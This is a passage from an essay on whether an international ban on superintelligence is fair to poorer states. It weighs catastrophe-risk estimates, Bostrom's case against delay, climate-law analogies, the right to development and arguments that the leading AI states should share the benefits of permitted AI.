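Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and respondents to an earlier survey put the combined chance of bad and extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are closer to 5%. So 15% is a reasonable judgement, but it can't be calculated from the surveys.

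The paper is about self-interest rather than fairness, and it does not model poorer states. Roussel and colleagues include only two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated, and they expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. Their formula can still describe a state with no chance of winning. If both powers race, that state's expected payoff is 85% of what a loser receives when the race ends safely, minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe, as in the example above. The state has no say in whether the two powers race or pause, but it suffers any catastrophe that results. A supporter of the ban would say that this is already unfair and that a ban would end it.

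Not all the governments that a ban would protect see the danger this way. Jahangir and Hendrix quote Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, who told the UN in September, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Yudkowsky and Soares expect that any nation would accept a ban if it understood the threat. Some reluctant governments may underestimate the threat, but others could understand it and still think that safe superintelligence would be worth a great deal to them.

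### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. For this reason, Bostrom (2026) objects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to treating a world without superintelligence as the safe option. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of superintelligence, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

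In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and safe superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. If launching it now has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching still increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true if *x* is below about 97%. In terms of the earlier example, *s* is a gain of 1,360 years and *C* is a loss of 40. Even if superintelligence added just 20 years, the limit would be about 33%, well above 15%.

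Waiting could make the launch safer, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. In his basic formula, the best delay is about nine years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and zero if it starts at 15%. In more elaborate models, it is often best to pause for some months or a few years once very capable systems exist and researchers can test them. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, want a halt that could last for decades.

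A long delay would probably harm poor people more than rich ones. If people had 30 years left instead of 40, the nine-year wait in the basic formula would shrink to about seven. People in poor countries are younger on average, but Bostrom argues that they still have fewer years ahead of them than people in rich countries. Poor people also have less to lose and more to gain from a radical change in living conditions. Bostrom concludes that anyone who gives priority to the worst off should want superintelligence sooner, and that the same applies to the old and the sick.

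This is a serious objection, because supporters of a ban usually claim to be protecting the people a delay would hurt. They can answer that a ban on superintelligence needn't stop medical progress, since even MIRI would permit narrow medical AI. Such AI may not cure ageing, but many people in poor countries die of conditions that doctors elsewhere already know how to treat. Superintelligence isn't needed to prevent these deaths, such as when a child dies of malaria because the clinic has run out of drugs.

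The calculation also assumes that everyone alive would receive the new medicine. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of a leading country might benefit more than others, but he doesn't address this in the paper. It matters a good deal for a poor country. If superintelligence added 20 years of life but only a tenth of the population received them, launching it would raise average life expectancy only if the risk were below about 5%. If that tenth could live for 1,400 years, the limit would still be about 77%. Unequal access therefore defeats the objection only if the medical gains are also fairly modest.

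Another answer is that people care about more than years of life. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations to later work. Abungu and colleagues point out that many communities in the Global South have traditions of care for future generations, which human extinction would violate. People who think this way might refuse a high risk of having no descendants, however many years taking it could add to their lives. Nor does age determine a person's view. Haggstrom was 58 when he wrote *full speed ahead*, a critical reply that describes Bostrom's position as accelerationism and calls it abhorrent in present circumstances.

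Bostrom doesn't use the models to recommend a policy, but he warns that a tightly enforced international prohibition could become permanent or lead towards a global totalitarian system. The objection is therefore strongest against a ban with no provision for ending it. Scher and colleagues want their ban to end once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. A poor state has good reason to insist on such a provision, because its people would lose a great deal if the ban outlasted the danger.

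### Mutual gain and fair division

Even a ban that leaves every state better off could divide the gains unfairly. If a boat owner demands a drowning swimmer's house as the price of rescue, the swimmer is better off accepting, since she would rather lose her house than her life. But she agrees only because her alternative is so bad, and hardly anyone would call the price fair.

A poor state could be in a similar position. In the case above where *C* is 10, the race is worth −0.65 to it, so it gains by signing even a ban worth 0. Suppose that adding cheap access to permitted AI would make the ban worth 0.5 to the state and leave the leaders only slightly worse off. The state could reasonably ask why it should settle for 0, and pointing out that 0 is more than −0.65 would not answer the question.

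Supporters can object that the boat owner takes something from the swimmer, whereas the leaders would mostly keep what they already had. Survival, the main benefit, is also the same for everyone. They might also worry that a long argument over terms would delay a treaty that everyone's life depends on.

These are good reasons not to delay the prohibition, but they don't settle the treaty's other terms, such as how votes and costs are divided. If a quick agreement matters so much, the leading AI states have as much reason to offer better terms as poorer states have to accept worse ones.

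The comparison with the boat owner may be too generous to the leading states, since the owner didn't push the swimmer into the water. If nobody has a right to expose other countries to a 15% risk of catastrophe, the ban should be compared with a world in which nobody is racing and Mozambique is already safe. By that comparison, the ban gives Mozambique nothing it wasn't entitled to and burdens it with duties under the treaty. The view that an equal ban is already fair instead compares the ban with what would probably happen without it, and by that measure Mozambique benefits enormously. That is the right comparison for a government deciding whether to sign, but it doesn't settle what the leading states owe in return.

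Mozambique would also contribute to the leading states' safety by complying. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to all countries, so the leaders' safety depends partly on everyone else keeping the rule. A state that helps produce a benefit usually has some claim to a say in how the gains are divided, even if it would have signed the ban alone.

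## The view that an equal ban denies poorer states the chance to develop

A critic can accept that a ban would make Mozambique safer and still object that the leading states grew rich and powerful without any such limit. The objection draws on older disputes about who may pollute the atmosphere, which economic policies poor countries may use and whether development is a human right. Some arguments from those disputes fit a ban on superintelligence much better than others.

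### Keeping what existed before the limit

Climate negotiators have argued for decades about grandfathering, which sets each country's emissions limit in proportion to its past emissions. Suppose a rich country emits 90 units of greenhouse gas a year, a poor country with the same population emits 10, and a treaty halves the total. Grandfathering would let the rich country emit 45 units and the poor one 5. An equal division would give them 25 each.

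Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, distinguishes a strong version of grandfathering, in which past emissions alone determine a country's share, from a moderate version, in which past emissions give a country some claim that other considerations can outweigh. Knight rejects the strong version because it would stop poor countries from developing enough to meet their people's basic needs. Even the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, didn't adopt the strong version. It limited rich countries to percentages of their 1990 emissions, from 92% for most of them to 110% for Iceland, and set no limits for poor ones.

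Few philosophers had defended grandfathering in any form before Bovens (2011). *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* starts from John Locke's account of property, in which settlers may fence off common land if they leave enough, and as good, for others and don't take more than they can use. When land runs short, the community stops further fencing but doesn't confiscate existing farms. Early factories used the atmosphere in a similar way, when their smoke did no noticeable harm to the climate. Bovens thinks that countries which invested then have some claim to keep emitting.

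That claim has limits. If a lake becomes crowded, Bovens sees little wrong with licensing the existing boats and admitting no more, because newcomers lose only a hobby, and they can buy someone's licence or drive to another lake. Permanent emission quotas based on past emissions would stop whole countries from industrialising and keep them in poverty. Bovens therefore supports quotas that start unequal and steadily converge, with rich countries helping to pay for the change.

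A training ceiling below the size of the leaders' past runs would let them keep the models they have already trained, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Under either draft treaty, a Brazilian company could not buy a training allowance from an American one, and if the treaty covered the world, it could not train the model in another country either. How much the company loses depends on what it can do instead. If it can run and adapt existing models, it loses far less than a country that can't build power stations.

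The danger from AI also arises differently from the danger from carbon emissions. Every tonne of carbon dioxide the United States emits leaves less room for India, but an American training run doesn't use up a budget that India could have used. The treaty would forbid a new run because that run might itself be dangerous. Supporters can therefore defend the exemption for old models without appealing to privilege, because people have used those models for years and know roughly what they can do, while a new run with better algorithms might produce something much more capable.

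This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify refusing every newcomer. If the Brazilian company repeated an old run with the old method and similar data, its model should be about as safe as the ones already in use. Inspectors would have to confirm that the method was the old one, but MIRI's draft already has them examine the code for smaller runs. Under that draft, the company could ask for an exception, which the United States or China could veto.

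Knight defends moderate grandfathering on a different ground, welfare. A given emissions allowance may do more good for people who already depend on high emissions, such as commuters who can't get to work without a car. By the same reasoning, a hospital that has organised its work around an AI model would suffer more from losing it than another hospital would from never having had one. This supports leaving old models in use but not stopping newcomers, because the first hospital loses nothing if somebody in Brazil trains a similar model.

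Knight also rejects Bovens's appeal to first use, since people born later never had a chance to make the first claim. A programmer who leaves university in Lagos in 2030, for example, could not have trained a large model in 2023. *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (Schuessler, 2017) rejects Bovens's argument too, but defends grandfathering on other grounds. A practical defence remains, which is that the leading states won't sign a treaty unless they keep what they have. That may be a good reason to accept their terms, but Knight and Bovens both point out that it doesn't make the terms fair.

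### Who climbed the ladder, and how

In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Chang (2002) argues that rich countries press poor ones to adopt free trade and strong patent laws, though they did without these policies while growing rich themselves. Britain protected its manufacturers heavily from 1721 until about 1860. The United States had the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, so its firms could freely copy foreign inventions. The ladder image comes from Friedrich List, a 19th-century German economist who thought Britain had used protection to reach the top and then preached free trade to the countries below.

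A ban on superintelligence doesn't fit this pattern very well. No state has become rich by building superintelligence, so nobody knows whether that route to development would work. The leading states would also be giving it up themselves, whereas Britain had already become rich. The parallel would be much closer if the United States built a superintelligence, ran its economy with it for ten years and then proposed a ban. Poorer states that worry about being denied a route to development therefore have a reason to want an equal ban early.

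Chip-making, by contrast, is an industry that states have already used to develop. South Korea and Taiwan built chip industries with extensive government support, and firms in many countries have caught up by studying the leaders' methods and finding cheaper ones. The restrictions on equipment and research in MIRI's draft would affect both routes, so Chang's argument is stronger against those articles than against the prohibition itself.

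Chang's history is disputed. Irwin (2004), in a review also titled *Kicking Away the Ladder*, objects that high tariffs coincided with fast growth in the United States, but there is no proof that one caused the other. The country also had a literate population, stable government and a huge internal market, and Irwin cites research which found that it overtook Britain mainly through productivity in services. Chang also looks only at countries that succeeded, which Irwin compares to finding that some very old people smoked without checking how many smokers died young. Likewise, an assessment of whether a chip plant is a good route to wealth should also count the governments that subsidised one and got little for their money.

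Irwin's other main objection is that trade rules leave poor countries fairly free to protect their industries, and that many choose not to because protection went badly before. A defender of MIRI's draft couldn't make the same point, because under the draft a state could not buy chip-making machines without the consent of two foreign powers. A chip plant might well be a poor investment, but a government could reasonably want to be free to build one anyway.

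### A right to development

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development on 4 December 1986. The vote was 146 to 1, with 8 abstentions, according to Subedi's introductory note for the UN's legal website, *Declaration on the Right to Development*. The United States cast the only vote against it, and Britain, Japan and West Germany were among those that abstained.

Article 1 of the United Nations declaration entitles "every human person and all peoples" to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. Mussi (2026) recounts in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development* that, during the drafting, richer states wanted a right for individuals and developing states wanted one for peoples, and the compromise was to include both. Article 1 doesn't list governments among the holders, but Subedi thinks the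 declaration can be read as giving them rights too, partly because Article 2 gives states a right to make their own development policies.

People hold this right mainly against their own state, which has the primary responsibility for creating the conditions for development. But states also have a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development", and developing countries usually rely on this duty when they make demands of rich ones. Mussi finds the duty vague because the declaration doesn't list specific steps that a state must take. Kenya could cite it in a complaint about a treaty that kept it from buying chips, but it couldn't work out from the declaration how many chips it was owed.

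Kenya also couldn't enforce the declaration, because it isn't legally binding. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights is binding and contains the same right, but only African states are parties to it. The African Commission applied the right in a case about the Endorois, a community displaced from its ancestral land in Kenya. The commission reasoned that the right covers both the process of development and its results, so a failure in either violates it. An African government that applied this reasoning to a ban might object to a treaty written without its people's participation, even if the treaty left them better off.

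A binding global treaty exists only as a draft. A UN working group adopted the final text of a covenant on 18 July 2023 and recommended that the General Assembly call a conference to turn it into a treaty. States have not yet done so. At a September 2026 meeting marking the declaration's 40th anniversary, China's representative was still urging them to move the process forward (Zhang 2026, *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*).

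The draft covenant would forbid states from directly impairing the right to development, and the official commentary extends this to foreseeable effects in other countries. States would also have to ensure that their decisions don't compromise the ability of present and future generations to develop. If the covenant came into force, Kenya could use the first duty to argue against limits on its chip purchases. It could use both to argue that the United States must stop its companies from racing to build superintelligence, since a catastrophe would end development for everyone.

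### Where a right to develop stops

A right to develop need not include a right to endanger other people, just as a town's right to build a factory wouldn't cover one that could explode and destroy the next valley. The 1986 declaration supports this only in part. Under Article 9, no one has a right to perform acts "aimed at" violating human rights, but a state that built superintelligence to end poverty wouldn't be aiming at any harm. Article 1 is more useful to supporters of a ban, because it describes development in which people can fully realise all their human rights, and a project with a substantial chance of killing them is hard to fit into that description.

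If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, then neither Mozambique nor the United States has a right to build it, and a ban on superintelligence alone does not unfairly deny poorer states the chance to develop. The objection is stronger against a low limit on training compute. MIRI sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP to leave a margin for error, but companies have already trained many models above that level without causing a catastrophe.

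A margin can be sensible, just as a speed limit of 30 outside a school is reasonable even though most people who drive past at 35 don't hit anyone. But the burden of this margin would fall unevenly. American and Chinese companies already have models from runs well above the ceiling, so they would lose little if they couldn't do another run of, say, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A Brazilian company that had never done one would lose much more. The more a treaty restricts harmless activity as a precaution, the stronger the case for giving something in return to those who lose by it.

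### Different duties, needs and luxuries

Climate law has a principle called common but differentiated responsibilities, which states adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. All states have to protect the environment, but those that did more of the damage, and have more money and technology, have to do more. The Kyoto Protocol applied this principle strongly by limiting only rich countries' emissions. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 also included action by most developing countries, but in slightly softer language. Bovens notes that developed countries "commit to implement" measures to reduce emissions, while developing countries "will implement" them. The least developed countries and small island states did not have to set targets.

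An exemption of that kind would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence. A poor country's first power stations add very little to global warming, but a single superintelligence built there could be as dangerous as one built in California. The prohibition therefore has to be the same for every state, though other duties can differ. For instance, frontier states could pay for inspections, or poorer states could have longer to move their chips into monitored sites, much as the Montreal Protocol gave them extra time to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The principle also supports charging the leading states more, because their companies created most of the danger.

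In 1993, the philosopher Henry Shue proposed another way to divide the burden, by distinguishing subsistence emissions from luxury emissions. A farmer's rice paddy and a sports car both give off greenhouse gases, but the farmer needs the rice to live. Shue considered it unfair to ask poor people to give up necessities so that richer people can keep luxuries.

Unlike rice, superintelligence isn't a subsistence need. Nobody depends on it for food, heat or schooling today, so a ban would not take away anyone's necessities. Bostrom's argument about the harm of waiting suggests a partial exception, because someone with a disease that only superintelligence could cure would have a real need for it. If people hope to get medicine from it, it isn't quite a luxury either. But it is an untried way of meeting needs and might kill the people who have them, whereas growing rice reliably feeds a family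 without putting the neighbours' lives at risk.

The same ordinary AI model can be close to a necessity when it helps a nurse in a clinic with no doctor, and a luxury when it writes shoe advertisements. A training ceiling limits computation regardless of how the model will be used. Suppose an American company kept using a model far above the ceiling to sell shoes, while a country with widespread malaria could not train one of the same size for its clinics. Shue's complaint would apply to that treaty unless the clinics could use the American model, or a similar one, at an affordable price.

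### What bodies in the Global South asked for in 2026

In July, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, which makes differentiated responsibilities for AI one of five demands to the UN's dialogue on AI governance. The others are an end to "AI extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on data, and investment in public computing power for the world. According to the two groups, a few American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. A treaty that left this concentration alone wouldn't satisfy them, but they might not oppose it, since none of their demands is for or against a ban on superintelligence.

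Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, also warns of dependence, in which developing countries could end up supplying data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. Danish works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, but writes in a personal capacity. The paper's main recommendations are to invest in digital skills, adapt regulation to each country's needs and take a leading part in international talks. They don't include a position on banning superintelligence.

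Diplomats also raised AI at the anniversary events for the declaration. In September, the African Group at the UN asked for the "meaningful operationalization of the right to development", and Guterres warned that AI could become a cause of exclusion. At a second event in October, China called for faster technology transfer to close the gap in AI and rejected unilateral sanctions as harmful to development, according to Xinhua's *China calls for stronger global cooperation to advance right to development* (2026). Uganda's representative, who chairs the coordinating bureau of the Non-Aligned Movement, wanted states to turn the declaration's principles into practical policies. None of the remarks in the two reports is about a superintelligence ban.

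Nigeria's vice president and Pakistan's foreign minister came closer to the subject at the UN in September when they warned about paranoia and gatekeeping, but neither mentioned a ban on superintelligence in those remarks either. It would be wrong to count any of these people or groups as opponents of a ban. They have asked for technology, computing power and a say in the rules, which a ban could include or leave out.

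China is in an awkward position because it speaks up for developing countries but is itself a frontier state. Under MIRI's draft, China could veto sales of chip-making equipment to the countries whose right to development it defends, and might have to help impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

### A national language model and a chip plant

Suppose Indonesia, a middle-income country with hundreds of languages, wants to train its own large language model and build a plant that can make AI chips. Several countries have begun similar efforts under the name "sovereign AI", and Danish cites an estimate that governments will put about $1.3 trillion into them by 2030. A ban that covered only superintelligence would allow both projects.

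If Indonesia trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the training limit in both drafts. The government could stay just under the limit by training a 20-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens, which would take 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, the government would still need permission from American and Chinese inspectors.

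Indonesia could also download a foreign model with 70 billion parameters and train it further. With approval, MIRI's draft allows 10²³ FLOP for this, enough to train the model on about 240 billion tokens. That is probably much more text than anyone could collect in Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak. The ceiling would therefore do little to hinder a government that mainly wants a model that is good at the country's languages. It would be more of an obstacle to becoming independent of foreign developers, because Indonesia's best model would always be built on someone else's. Miotti's draft, read literally, would forbid Indonesia even to possess the foreign model if its original training had exceeded the ceiling.

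The chip plant would face the opposite situation, because Miotti's draft would leave Indonesia free to buy the machines from any willing seller, while MIRI's would require American and Chinese consent. The two powers would have a legitimate worry that a plant that makes AI chips could supply a secret project. They would also have a commercial interest in refusing, and Indonesia would find it hard to tell which motive was behind a refusal. A treaty could reduce the problem by letting states freely build plants that make only older chips, for cars and refrigerators, and by requiring any state that refuses consent to publish its reasons.

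Indonesia might also have started building before the treaty took effect. If American factories may continue because their owners invested when doing so was lawful and seemed harmless, the same argument applies to a half-finished Indonesian plant. Protecting only working factories would need another justification, such as the greater difficulty of monitoring new ones.

In the poorest countries, a lack of money would usually stop such projects long before a treaty did. Danish reports that only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94% in high-income ones, and that closing the world's digital divide by 2030 would cost between $2.6 trillion and $2.8 trillion. Such a country's government might object to a limit on its future, but removing the limit would not bring more of its people online.

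## The view that a ban is fair only if benefits are shared

If poverty holds the least developed countries back more than a treaty would, the treaty could address their poverty by giving them money, access to AI models or computing time. People who hold the third view accept that nobody should build superintelligence, but they think a ban is unfair unless the leading states share the benefits of the AI that remains lawful. Their reasons differ, and some people have several.

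### Inducement, compensation and debt

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate the most advanced AI, share its benefits and keep AI chips from states that refuse to take part. This is regulation rather than a ban, but it raises the same question about sharing. O'Keefe argues that sharing would "drive broad adoption" of the scheme and "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation", and that using the gains from AI to lift the whole world economy is "a moral imperative".

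An inducement only has to be large enough to persuade a state to sign. The United Arab Emirates, which has money and a large AI data centre, could hold out for a generous offer. Niger has little leverage and might get very little, especially if sanctions cost less than benefits. Scher and colleagues would offer states benefits for joining, but would turn to sanctions where they needed stronger incentives. Inducements therefore depend on bargaining power rather than fairness. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends sharing benefits to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI, but acknowledges that there are other reasons to share them.

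The reason for sharing benefits also affects who controls the terms. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that powerful states could use shared benefits to put pressure on weaker ones, or withdraw them once the recipients rely on them. A state has little ground to object to the giver's conditions if the benefits are a reward for signing, but much more if they are owed to it.

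If Niger's government refused to sign the ban, it would lose any reward for joining, and it could hardly ask for compensation for limits it wasn't obeying. But if the people of Niger have a claim to share in the benefits of AI whether or not their government joins, they would still have it. For example, a sick child's claim to medicine doesn't depend on whether her government signed an AI treaty.

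### Paying for the precautions

The argument for compensation has four premises:

1. Companies in the leading states created the danger, with their governments' permission or support.
2. To contain it, all states have to accept limits and inspections, including those that had no part in creating it.
3. The leading states keep most of the permitted AI.
4. Those who create a danger should compensate others for what it costs them to contain it.

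It follows that the leading states owe the others compensation.

Suppose gas leaks from a chemical works, and every household nearby has to stop using its stove and let inspectors into the kitchen. The households can reasonably bill the company. If the gas had seeped out of the ground naturally, they would have no one to bill, so the argument depends on the claim that the leading states created the danger. The company would owe the same amount if the works had closed, so the argument doesn't require that the leading states keep most of the permitted AI, although a company that is still making money has less excuse for not paying.

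Compensation depends on what each state gave up, so this argument gives the poorest states the weakest claim. If no state has a right to build superintelligence, states can claim compensation only for inspections and for harmless projects they have to abandon as a precaution. Suppose a low training ceiling and limits on chip-making cost France $5 billion and Niger $1 million. Full compensation would then pay France 5,000 times as much as Niger. If the ban covered only superintelligence, Niger could claim almost nothing.

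Some rich states would have trouble claiming compensation. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines helped make the race possible. But even if the Netherlands were excluded, compensation would mostly benefit countries that had AI projects to lose, so the case for helping the poorest needs a different argument.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, briefly mention the possibility that developers owe payment to everyone they expose to risk. A person in Niger would have roughly the same claim as a person in France, and a ban wouldn't cancel what developers already owed for the years before it. However, people usually pay for harm rather than for risks that caused none. A driver who speeds through a village without hitting anyone may get a fine, but doesn't have to compensate each villager.

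### The claim that everyone should benefit

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh focus mostly on a broader argument that doesn't depend on risk. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Mothers and babies elsewhere went on dying in births that the forceps could have made safer. In 1959, by contrast, an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use it for free.

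Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone, including people who did nothing to create advanced technology, has a claim to benefit materially from it. This means that people must actually receive goods or services they can use, so offering a cheap chatbot to a villager without electricity would not satisfy the claim. They count technology as advanced if it is both transformational, with a profound effect on many parts of life, and beneficial, in that people can expect it to create enormous value if they distribute and use it well. Inventors may still earn more than other people, but they may not keep all the benefits.

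The first of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments is about human rights. They argue that people have rights to food, health and education, and have a claim to a technology when it is necessary for meeting those rights or is the best feasible way to meet them. They acknowledge that AI is not yet necessary in most cases, and that the duty to meet these rights falls first on a person's own state. If that state can't or won't act, the duty may pass to whoever is able to help. The claim ends once people's basic needs are met.

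The argument from beneficence has no such cap. Its strict form requires everyone to bring about the best possible outcome, which many philosophers reject as too demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a milder version, in which people who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. A developer might object that advanced AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that this cost is small relative to the possible gains for the world, but they admit that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too.

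Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also appeal to luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to deserve the difference. They argue that if this is unfair, those who were luckier have some responsibility to correct it, and that technology is a powerful way to do so. Many people would agree that the difference is unfair but deny that it gives them a duty to act. Others might ask why the lucky should share technology rather than money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that transfers of money on the necessary scale aren't happening.

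The fourth argument is that no company builds AI alone. Developers draw on mathematics that goes back to Leibniz and Boole, on publicly funded universities, and on the work of miners and teachers around the world. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, wants the UN's new panel of AI scientists to work out how much value companies extract from developing countries' data, and how those countries could keep more of it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) concludes that a country that hosts a leading AI company doesn't necessarily have the only legitimate claim to tax its profits.

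A critic could object that a farmer on a remote island contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can separate the contributions of billions of people, so it is more practical to include everyone. They also suggest that humanity may own the earth's natural resources in common, which would give the farmer a claim to some return on the minerals in a chip.

This argument is in slight tension with the case for compensation, because if the whole world helped to create AI, the whole world might seem to share the blame for its dangers. But a miner who dug up the cobalt didn't decide to race towards superintelligence, and workers can deserve their wages without being responsible for what the owner does with the factory.

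Finally, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy is unjust. Powerful states enforce its rules, which shape people's lives without their consent. About 650 million people are hungry and 150 million children are stunted, and some trade rules protect industries in rich countries while harming those in poor ones. Those who benefit from this system, including AI companies, share a duty to correct it. Philosophers disagree about how much equality justice requires between countries, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the present economy fails even the less demanding standards.

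They don't regard any of the five arguments as decisive by itself, but the arguments have different gaps, so one can support the case where another falls short. The argument from human rights has the widest support, but it justifies sharing only up to a limit. Mozambique is still far below that limit. Norway passed it long ago, so a Norwegian claim to a share of American AI profits would have to rest on a more contested argument, such as one based on Norway's contributions to science.

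### The right to benefit from science

The human rights argument also has a basis in law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and a 1966 treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, made this right binding on its parties. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) concludes that closing the AI gap between countries is a duty under the covenant rather than charity. China is a party to the covenant. The United States signed it under President Carter but has never ratified it, according to CSIS's *Whither the United States on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights?*, so its main obligation here is moral, not legal.

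The most detailed interpretation of the right to benefit from science is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020). The committee wants states to share the benefits of science internationally, particularly with developing countries and poor communities, and to make agreements that prevent the worst risks from dangerous technologies. A ban with benefit-sharing would fit both aims.

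But the committee reads the covenant as giving people a right to take part in science as well as to receive its products. Xanthaki, the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, took up the same theme in *Right to participate in science* (2024). If a Kenyan hospital could use an American model for free, its patients would enjoy the benefits of science, but a Kenyan computer scientist who wanted to study new training methods would not be taking part in it. MIRI's draft would restrict that research in America too. Even so, the committee warns that telling poor states to concentrate on applied science widens the gap in knowledge and power, and the draft would leave mostly applied work open to a country without large models of its own.

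States may limit the right if they do so by law, for the general welfare, and in the least restrictive way that works. The committee requires especially strong justification for limits on the content of research. It gives the example of drug treaties, which have hindered research on substances such as cannabis even where there is credible evidence of medical uses, and asks states to revise such policies regularly. A ban on superintelligence would probably meet these requirements if the danger is real. Limits on research into training methods are harder to justify. Scher and colleagues would answer that without such limits, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that monitoring everybody's computer would be much worse than limiting research.

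Effoduh and colleagues propose four tests of whether an arrangement is just to poorer countries: how it allocates benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether it builds capacity. MIRI's draft does well on costs, because the United States and China would at first fund the regular budget. It does badly on the other three, because no article requires anyone to share benefits, two states control the Executive Council, and MIRI's offers of technical help are not in the draft itself.

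### What the claim covers under a ban

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't discuss a ban, but they define advanced technology to include only technology that people can expect to be beneficial. This suggests that if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its creators, no one has a claim to share in it. A poor state therefore couldn't use their argument to demand superintelligence, or payment for not having it. If researchers later found a way to build it safely, the claim would then cover it.

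The claim to shared benefits would still apply to AI that the ban permits. Models that can write software, translate and answer medical questions seem likely to change many parts of life even if nobody trains a larger one. The claim would also cover later, narrower systems, such as those for drug discovery. But it might be weaker than Gabriel and Kasirzadeh imagine, because their argument rests partly on the enormous gains they expect from future AI, and a ban would prevent some of those gains.

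The claim is also compatible with keeping dangerous knowledge secret. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that when a technology can do great harm as well as good, developers may have to withhold the knowledge behind it and share its benefits through tools and services. An American company could therefore satisfy the claim by running a model for Kenyan clinics without handing over the weights or the training method, though the clinics would then depend on the company.

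### Whether the fault lies with the ban or the world

A critic of the third view can point out that none of the five arguments depends on a ban. Children in sub-Saharan Africa would be just as unlucky if nobody had ever proposed a treaty. If rich states owe their countries a share of AI's benefits, they owe it with or without a ban, and failing to share them would be unfair but wouldn't make the ban unfair. A law against drunk driving doesn't become unfair because some drivers live in bad housing, even if the government ought to improve the housing.

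This is the best reply to the third view, and against a ban on superintelligence alone I think it mostly succeeds.

The reply is weaker against a treaty that takes away other ways of getting AI. Suppose a town forbids new wells because the ground is sinking, but lets existing wells stay open. Before the rule, a family with a well had at most a general duty to help thirsty neighbours. Afterwards, the family owes them water at a fair price, because the rule stops them from digging their own wells. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's own account supports this, since they think the strength of a person's claim depends partly on what other help is available.

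How much a treaty takes from states depends on what they would have had without it. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling at the recent rate, in five years a university with 16 H100s could take about a month to match a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today. MIRI's limits on research would remove this chance to catch up by waiting, though the university could still download an older model. Without a treaty, markets might also have spread much of AI's benefit. Dennis and colleagues note that the main American chatbots were already available in most countries by January 2025, and that deliberate sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly by itself. A treaty that kept out new competitors would make such rapid spread less likely.

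A ban could also turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Companies often lose their leads, but a rival can't overtake a company when a treaty backed by inspections and sanctions protects that company's lead. Such a treaty would be one of the coercive global rules in Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument about the world economy, so the states that wrote it would have to justify its effects to everyone living under it. They could fairly point out that it also prevents the far greater inequality that superintelligence might bring. That is a good reason for the ban, but it doesn't explain why the leading states should be free to deny other members access to the models it still allows.

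The committee's interpretation of the covenant offers some legal support for putting the duty in the treaty itself. The committee wants international agreements to help developing countries build the capacity to produce scientific knowledge and benefit from it, although it says this in a passage mainly about intellectual property.

The third view is therefore right only about some bans. A treaty that forbids only superintelligence can be fair without a clause on sharing benefits, even if rich states are failing in their other duties. But a treaty that also limits ordinary training, research and chip-making creates a new obligation to the states whose alternatives it removes.

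### How much the leading states owe

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to "something significant", but they don't set an amount. Their arguments support at least three different standards.

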